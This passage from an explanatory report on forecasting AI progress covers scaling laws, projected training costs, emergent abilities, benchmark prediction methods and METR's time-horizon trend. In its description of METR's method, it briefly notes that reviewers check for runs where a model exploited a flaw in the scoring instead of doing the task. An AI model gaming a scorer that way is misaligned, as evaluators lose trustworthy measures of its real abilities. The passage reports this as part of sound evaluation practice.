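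Better evidence for generality came from what single models could do. After seeing five English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would translate a sixth, though badly, without special training for the task. Amodei expected this early ability to improve with scale, and he was right. But he based his forecast on a model that was trained on broad data and already showed signs of many abilities, which is a much better basis than the scaling curve for speech.

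A later experiment tested how well the rate of improvement in text models carries over to speech. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer (2024) trained models to predict recorded English speech without any text. Their grammar and grasp of meaning improved predictably with compute, as in text models, but up to a thousand times more slowly. Applying the text curve to speech would have predicted the right shape but greatly underestimated the compute needed.

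## Forecasts of cost and delay drawn from narrow benchmarks

Amodei saw steady improvement in a few domains and expected much more. Other researchers used similar evidence to estimate how much longer it would take to reach human-level performance, or how much it would cost. Three of their forecasts, from 2012, 2019 and 2020, contain numbers we can compare with later events.

### Hanson's survey of subfields

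In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference on probability in AI. He asked people with 20 years in AI how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson put the share at 5% to 10%. The others roughly agreed and had not noticed any acceleration.

A field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years in total, so it has 180 left. A field that covers 5% in that time has 380 left. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries", if other subfields were similar and the pace stayed the same.

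He went on collecting answers until 2017. The last column of this table applies the same arithmetic to some of them:

| Expert | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Human level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
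| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3990 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5990 |

To get one date for AI in general from a list of subfields, a forecaster has to decide how many of them must reach human level. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used the median subfield, which gave 372 years from 2020. The same calculation on 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years.

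Part of the gap comes from differences in experience. Among respondents in 2016 with less than 10 years in their subfield, the median was 24 years, and among the eight with at least 20 years, it was 142. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen only the period of fast progress, or that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

Experts also gave much earlier dates when asked for one directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that such surveys put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

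The weakest part of Hanson's forecast is its assumption that progress continues at a constant pace. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first 20 years, it needs 380 more years at a constant pace, but only 68 if its pace doubles every 20 years. Its researchers could easily miss that acceleration, because the field moves only 1.4 times as fast in the second decade as in the first. If the pace doubles every five years, the field needs only 21 more years. Four of the people Hanson asked reported acceleration, all of them in 2014 or later.

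The estimates for language were the first to prove wrong. By 2025, machine translations between several major languages were as good as ordinary professional work, and the same general models could also answer exam questions and write programs. Cardie's and Kautz's answers may have accurately described the pace of the previous 20 years, but that pace changed.

Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could count only the areas that had progressed well. But his calculation treated progress in each subfield as separate, and models trained on broad text later made progress in several of them at once.

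### Data and model sizes for expert targets

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos of Baidu used the learning curves from their 2017 study to estimate how much data and how large a model it would take to reach much lower errors. They chose the targets by asking deep learning experts and consulting estimates of the lowest possible error, then solved the power law for the amount of data. For images, the target meant cutting the error by a factor of 3.88, and with an exponent of −0.309 that takes 3.88^(1/0.309), or about 80 times as much data. They used a second power law to calculate the model size needed to make use of the data.

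| Task | Error then | Target | Data needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (loss per word) | 3.37 | 2.48 | 77 billion words (100×) | 23.8 billion (23×) |
| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.30 | 0.70 | 3.4 trillion characters (971×) | 146 billion (456×) |
| Translation (wrong tokens) | 28% | 12% | 97.4 billion tokens (750×) | 18.9 billion (90×) |
| Speech (wrong characters) | 9.5% | 4% | 14 billion characters (33×) | 727 million (6.6×) |
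| ImageNet (wrong first guesses) | 19.4% | 5% | 103 million photographs (81×) | 732 million (12×) |

One pass through the data on a single chip would have taken about three months for speech or images, 84 years for words and 9,600 years for characters. Hestness and colleagues treated this as an engineering problem and worked out how a design needing less computation could get through the word data in about six days on 1,024 chips.

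The projection for text came true quickly. GPT-3 passed it in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. It probably reached the word target as well, since its loss of 1.73 per token is about 2.3 per word, at about four tokens for every three English words. A similar conversion gives about 0.6 bits per character, which beats the character target with roughly a third of the projected text. These comparisons are loose, because the test texts differ and web pages contain many repeated phrases that are easy to predict.

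Baidu's speech dataset held 11,940 hours, so 33 times as much would be about 394,000 hours. Whisper's training data included slightly more English transcription than that. Its developers reported word error rates on other tests, so their figures don't show whether it met the target of a 4% character error rate on Baidu's test. The multiplier is also doubtful, because the published exponent for speech implies about 20 times the data instead of 33.

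The image projection failed. Zhai and colleagues trained models with more than twice the projected parameters on up to 3 billion images, about 30 times the projected number, but their error stayed above 5%. The specialist model EVA-02 still had an error rate of 8.7% in a 2026 comparison. Hestness and colleagues knew that real curves probably end in a floor, but the formula they solved had none. Many of ImageNet's labels are also wrong.

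The projection for translation estimated how much translated text a specialised system would need. This estimate soon mattered less, because many of the best translation systems in 2025 were general language models that had learned mostly from ordinary text.

### The price of lower error on five benchmarks

A group led by Neil Thompson at MIT drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). They collected 1,058 papers to find out how much computing power it takes to reduce error, and had enough data for five tasks: recognising images, locating objects in photographs, answering questions about a passage, finding names in text, and translation.

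In theory, the typical error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. If the model has to grow as fast as the data, each example also needs four times the computation, which makes the total at least 16 times as large. Computation therefore rises with at least the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

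The real figure for ImageNet was much worse. Error fell with computation at a slope of about −0.11 on logarithmic axes, so computation rises with about the ninth power of performance. Halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to 128 to about 15,000 times as much computation.

The points on this line are different designs by different teams, so it is not a scaling curve in the strict sense. Computation explained only 43% of the variation in performance. It was measured as the number of operations in a single pass through the trained network, because few papers gave enough detail about training.

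Thompson and colleagues therefore estimated the computation for all five tasks a second way, from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. By that measure, computation rose with about the 14th power of performance on ImageNet, the 7.7th on question answering and roughly the 50th on the other three tasks.

They then projected the cost of reaching lower errors. They gave computation in gigaflops, which are billions of operations, so the 10^19 gigaflops for an ImageNet error of 5% are 10^28 operations:

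| Task | Error in 2020 | Target | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10^28 | $10^11 |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | 10^37 | $10^20 |
| Answering questions | 4.6% | 2% | 10^24 | $10^7 |
| Locating objects | 46.7% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 |
| English-to-French translation | 54.4% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 |
| Finding names | 6.5% | 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 |

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend $10^35. They meant the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become. But they also wrote that on current trends "it will not be possible for deep learning to hit these benchmarks", and that the limits would soon constrain a range of applications. Performance would stagnate unless researchers made deep learning far more efficient or moved to other kinds of machine learning.

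The projections are very sensitive to the choice of formula. The table uses a power law, but an exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and put the 5% ImageNet target at 10^36 operations, 100 million times the power-law estimate.

The forecast also depends on the choice of measure. Getting from 11.5% to 5% means improving performance by a factor of 2.3. The ninth power of 2.3 is about 1,800 and the 14th power is about 116,000, so the published increase of 10^5 evidently comes from the measure that uses the 14th power. Starting from the same 10^23 operations, the ninth power gives about 2 × 10^26.

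### The largest training runs in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. This is a twentieth of the 10^28 operations projected for ImageNet, but more than twice what the ninth-power line implies. It is also over 100 times the computation for the character model that would have taken one chip 9,600 years to train.

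Developers have scaled up language models mainly by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year.

Training costs are still far below $100 billion. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the record was still in that range in July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. If Grok 4 cost about $500 million, then at the same rate 10^28 operations would now cost roughly $10 billion, a tenth of the projected $100 billion.

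Many of the strongest models took less computation to train than Grok 4. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took under 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. The largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

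Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling studies and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which the size of a single run does not show.

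### Test floors, efficiency and general text

Thompson and colleagues were right that further gains on ImageNet would come slowly. Error fell from 11.5% in the record they used to 8.7% with EVA-02, a drop of about a quarter. During the ImageNet contest, error had fallen by about 30% every year, although the contest allowed five guesses per photograph.

Flaws in the test explain much of this slowdown. If about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, as the most detailed relabelling suggests, a system that recognised every object correctly would have an error rate of about 12%. To reach an error rate of 5%, it would have to match more than half of the wrong labels.

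The translation target had a similar problem. The error of 54.4% appears to be 100 minus the score on BLEU, the word-matching measure. An error of 30% would then mean a BLEU score of 70, which even a professional translator would rarely reach. Machine translation matched ordinary professional translators in several languages without anyone spending $10^15.

Efficiency gains made the required computation less prohibitive than it looked. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, six years would reduce the 10^28 operations needed for ImageNet to 10^26, fewer than Grok 4 used. They doubted, however, that the estimate applied to the best systems and not only to average ones.

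Others think algorithms have improved more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. After six years at that rate, training would still take about 2 × 10^27 operations, four times what Grok 4 used. This need not contradict Kaplan, since better training data and reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the core method.

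The move to pretraining on general text is probably the main reason developers were willing to pay for 10,000 times as much computation. Label errors and efficiency do not explain that willingness. Thompson and colleagues priced each benchmark separately, as if someone had to pay for lower error in translation and in question answering one at a time. A general language model spreads the cost of one training run over these tasks and thousands of others, including programming, which was not among the five benchmarks. Several companies have paid more than $100 million for a model that can do many kinds of work, though few would pay that much for a slightly better score at finding names in text.

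## Language models: from prediction error to abilities

A company that pays for a large training run wants to know in advance whether the model will be able to do what users care about, such as writing a program or answering an exam question. Scaling curves like those from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams predict the model's loss, and getting from loss to such abilities is the second of the five steps. People often treat the loss curve as a measure of general capability because the training text covers so many subjects.

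### The two-stage forecast

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two stages. They first extend the loss curve of some small models to the planned amount of compute. They then fit a second curve, of benchmark score against loss, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

The second curve is often S-shaped, because models with a high loss guess at random and models with a very low loss get nearly everything right. Suppose that scores on a test with four-option questions follow this formula:

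score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 2)))

At a loss of 1.95 the score is 72%, but a developer who had predicted a loss of 1.90 would expect 80%. An error of less than 3% in the predicted loss thus produces an error of 8 percentage points in the predicted score, and any error in the second curve adds to that. The second curve is also hard to fit at high losses. The score rises by only half a point as the loss falls from 3 to 2.5, so a developer whose models all fall in that range has almost no change in score to fit the curve to.

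Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured how much these errors matter. They fitted forecasts to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and checked them on runs up to 6.7 times as large. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, two-stage forecasts missed the true score by 6.4% to 6.7% of its value on average. A formula that skips the loss missed by only 2.0%:

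−ln(Q) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, A and α are constants for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. The direct formula's average error across the study's 12 benchmarks was 4.7%. The error ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a programming test.

### The GPT-4 predictions

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

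OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast went directly from compute to score:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but the logarithmic average corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

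The company recorded its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method succeeded over a thousandfold range, but it works only on problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore predicted how reliably GPT-4 would do things that smaller models could already do occasionally. The report gives no such forecast for professional exams, where the change was more striking. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%.

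### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities that seem to be missing from small models and then appear in large ones, which it calls emergent. On three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

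A flat stretch in a scaling curve can easily mislead people. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

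The way researchers score a test can also produce a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^20:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

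As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the error per step falls from 20% to 5%. If that error follows a power law with an exponent of −0.3, it falls smoothly as the resource increases about 100-fold. Success on the whole task rises about thirtyfold. A small test makes this rise look even sharper. On 100 such tasks, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 per step has a 92% chance of scoring zero, and a model at 0.80 has a 31% chance.

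*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that most reported jumps come from the choice of score. The paper tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size when only a completely correct answer counted, but performance on the same answers improved smoothly when the score was the number of tokens that needed correcting. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure.

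They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests that had supplied many of the examples. More than 92% of the jumps claimed there came from two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both mark each answer 1 or 0. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with a score based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

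Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling while the scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that they could not predict from this the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

A jump in success also matters to users even if its cause is smooth. A model that completes a 20-step job 36% of the time is useful in ways that one with a 1% success rate is not. Forecasting the jump requires measuring accuracy per step and knowing how the steps combine. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, which can change the forecast substantially. If a model gets every step right on half of the tasks and 60% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 80%, but it completes 50% of the tasks instead of the 1% expected if mistakes were independent.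 A model that finds and repairs its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

### What remains sudden

Some abilities still start abruptly when measured with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On 8 of 12 test sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

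For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. This measure has no all-or-nothing threshold, yet it too started to rise only when the loss fell below a certain level. A second smooth measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. On a four-option question, choosing one option at random with full confidence gives an average score of 1.5, while spreading the probability evenly gives 0.75.

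The choice of score therefore explains many jumps but not all of them. In these exam results, improvement starts suddenly, at a break in the curve, and is gradual after that. Someone with only the weaker models could not have told from their exam scores how close the break was. The loss value of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

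### When loss tracks ability

The same experiments provide good evidence for using loss as a broad measure of ability. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss scored about the same on each of the 12 test sets, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had processed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie et al., 2026) relies on the same regularity and cites evidence that it holds across network designs and ways of splitting text into tokens. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models trained with different strategies for expanding limited data also fell on one curve of task performance against loss.

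All this holds only while the training data stay the same. Krajewski and colleagues normally trained their models on 75% web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. When they used web text alone, scores on general questions still followed their formula, but scores in programming and mathematics were at chance level. A single loss curve can be used to predict many abilities because the training text contains material relevant to each. It gives little reason to expect progress in domains the text leaves out.

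Loss is also a poor way to compare models from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on web text and by their scores on six difficult tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.36. The models differed in both their data and their training after the text-prediction stage, and either difference could weaken the correlation.

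Even models trained in similar ways often give untidy results on individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for cases where this formula fitted closely:

score = a·e^(c × loss) + b

The score then lies on a straight line when plotted against e^(c × loss), which makes it easy to extrapolate. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

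Small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. The choice of text used to measure loss also mattered. When researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on one web collection answered questions about a passage better at a given loss than models trained on another, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

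The 39% figure may underestimate how predictable tasks are, because the models were small and some tasks may have been too hard for them. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but it did show one in another study with a wider range. Krajewski and colleagues got much more regular results on 12 popular benchmarks, but they used one training recipe and left out runs less than five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better methods might overcome. For now, a forecaster has to check each new task and setup before trusting the formula.

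### Broken power laws

A formula with a single slope cannot describe a curve that is flat at first and then improves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* joins several power laws smoothly together. With one break, the formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error, x is the resource, a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. The break lies at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1, so the curve above the floor is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

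In the paper's tests, this formula best predicted larger-scale results on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The best of four simpler formulas did so on only 14% of the image tasks. But most of these tests fitted the curve to data from around a break, so the change of slope was already visible.

When a break lies beyond the data, measurements from well below it contain almost no information about where it is or how steep the curve becomes afterwards. If c₁ is 0.4 and f is 0.5, the bracket lowers the error by only 0.2% at a tenth of the distance to the break, too little to notice in a real experiment. At 100 times the distance, it lowers the error by 84%. Lourie and colleagues argue similarly that, for emergent abilities, a function that describes the curve on one side of a break does not apply on the other.

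The broken power law's extra flexibility does not always help with short extrapolations either. In the tests by Krajewski and colleagues, its predictions were off by 5.0% on average across the 12 benchmarks, slightly more than the simpler formula's.

### Small experiments in 2026

Newer methods are designed to detect signs of an ability before it appears in test scores. Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. One of their measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps of a correct solution, so these measures can distinguish between models that all score at chance.

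Combinations of such measures ranked the 18 models much better than loss did, with a correlation of 0.81. Patel and colleagues also used tiny models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they ordered over 85% of pairs of collections correctly. This is impressive because changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. The method predicts only which collection is better, not how good the resulting model will be.

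To predict actual scores, they followed a single model with 7 billion parameters. They used its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten, and on one set of science questions it missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exactly right.

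In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 earlier training runs instead of using a fixed formula. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. S-shaped curves fitted to each task had an average error of 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later losses. The network also predicted ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, which did so 77.6% of the time. The errors of the S-shaped curves and the broken power law were about four times as large for unfamiliar families of models as for familiar ones.

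Predictability also depends on the measure used. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that trends are generally smoother in bits per byte than in accuracy. Bits per byte is a form of loss that shows how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than most individual scores, partly because ups and downs on different tasks cancel out.

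Training the small models carefully also helps. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. A missing trend in small models can therefore result from poor settings.

### Which forecasts are reliable

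These results support some kinds of forecast much better than others:

| Forecast | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the same data and methods | Up to 10,000 times the compute | Very accurate for GPT-4 |
| Success on coding problems that small models sometimes solve | Up to 1,000 times the compute | Accurate for most groups of problems |
| Benchmark scores already above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | About 5% off on average |
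| Scores later in the same training run | 5 to 18 times as far into training | About 2 points off on average |
| Which of two training collections is better | About 100,000 times the compute | Right for over 85% of pairs |
| An ability that no model has yet shown | – | No reliable method |

The two longest-range forecasts of GPT-4's performance cover only one model from one developer, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. The largest runs in the benchmark study by Krajewski and colleagues used about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Developers may have better forecasts for models on Grok 4's scale, but outsiders cannot check them.

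The table also covers a narrow range of tasks, nearly all of them short questions with a fixed answer or small programs with automatic tests. Patel and colleagues did not test their method on open-ended writing, translation or multi-step work with tools, and they have not shown that it can extrapolate accuracy on hard reasoning problems. Most of the forecasts also stop at the end of text-prediction training, before the reinforcement learning that has since produced much of the progress in mathematics. For long tasks, forecasters have mostly relied on trends over time instead.

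## Software tasks: the time-horizon trend tested in other domains

For longer tasks, forecasters have relied mostly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

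The time-horizon trend is a trend over time, not a scaling curve. Nearly all of the tasks used to measure it involved software, but people soon used it to forecast when AI would do most kinds of work.

METR measures task length because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seem to have the skills for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. The earlier 20-step example illustrated this problem.

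### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

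The model then attempts each task six times, with tools for running code, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 at METR's average β of 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 92% of tasks that take people 7.5 minutes, 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

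The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

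### The trend in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. This table gives some of the results, with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
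| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks left the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened the recent one:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
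| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, so the first row is not an independent check. The choice of row matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. METR thinks the recent trend became steeper because the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

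Models then became too capable for METR's existing tasks, and when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

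### Forecasts built on the trend

In its original paper, METR extended the trend line to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) and projected that AI would reach them in 2030. Getting there from one-hour tasks in early 2025 takes about 7.4 doublings. AI would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or in the second half of 2027 at the four-month pace that METR tentatively saw in 2024.

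*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, made a much bolder forecast based partly on the same trend. The trend helped to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply (Ho, 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*). In the scenario, these coders speed up AI research, which extends superhuman ability from coding to all other domains.

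*AI 2027* also assumed that the doublings would come faster and faster. One reasonable argument for this is that an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on how quickly the doublings speed up. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 160 hours after 32 months and infinity after five years. If each takes 5% less, it reaches 160 hours after 38 months but infinity after ten years. Early data can hardly distinguish these curves. According to a METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, changing a similar parameter in a later AI Futures model can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to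 2050.

Early results fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A reader replied that the scenario's accelerating curve showed four hours by the end of that year, almost ten times as long.

Some shorter-term forecasts predicted too much progress and others too little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

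On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and at slightly less than two doublings a year it would have grown to just under 20. Cotra added a few hours in case progress was speeding up. Five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already much closer to the predicted 24. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

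### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested whether the trend held beyond METR's own tasks. It used nine existing benchmarks that had published model scores and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. This method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's typical task.

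| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

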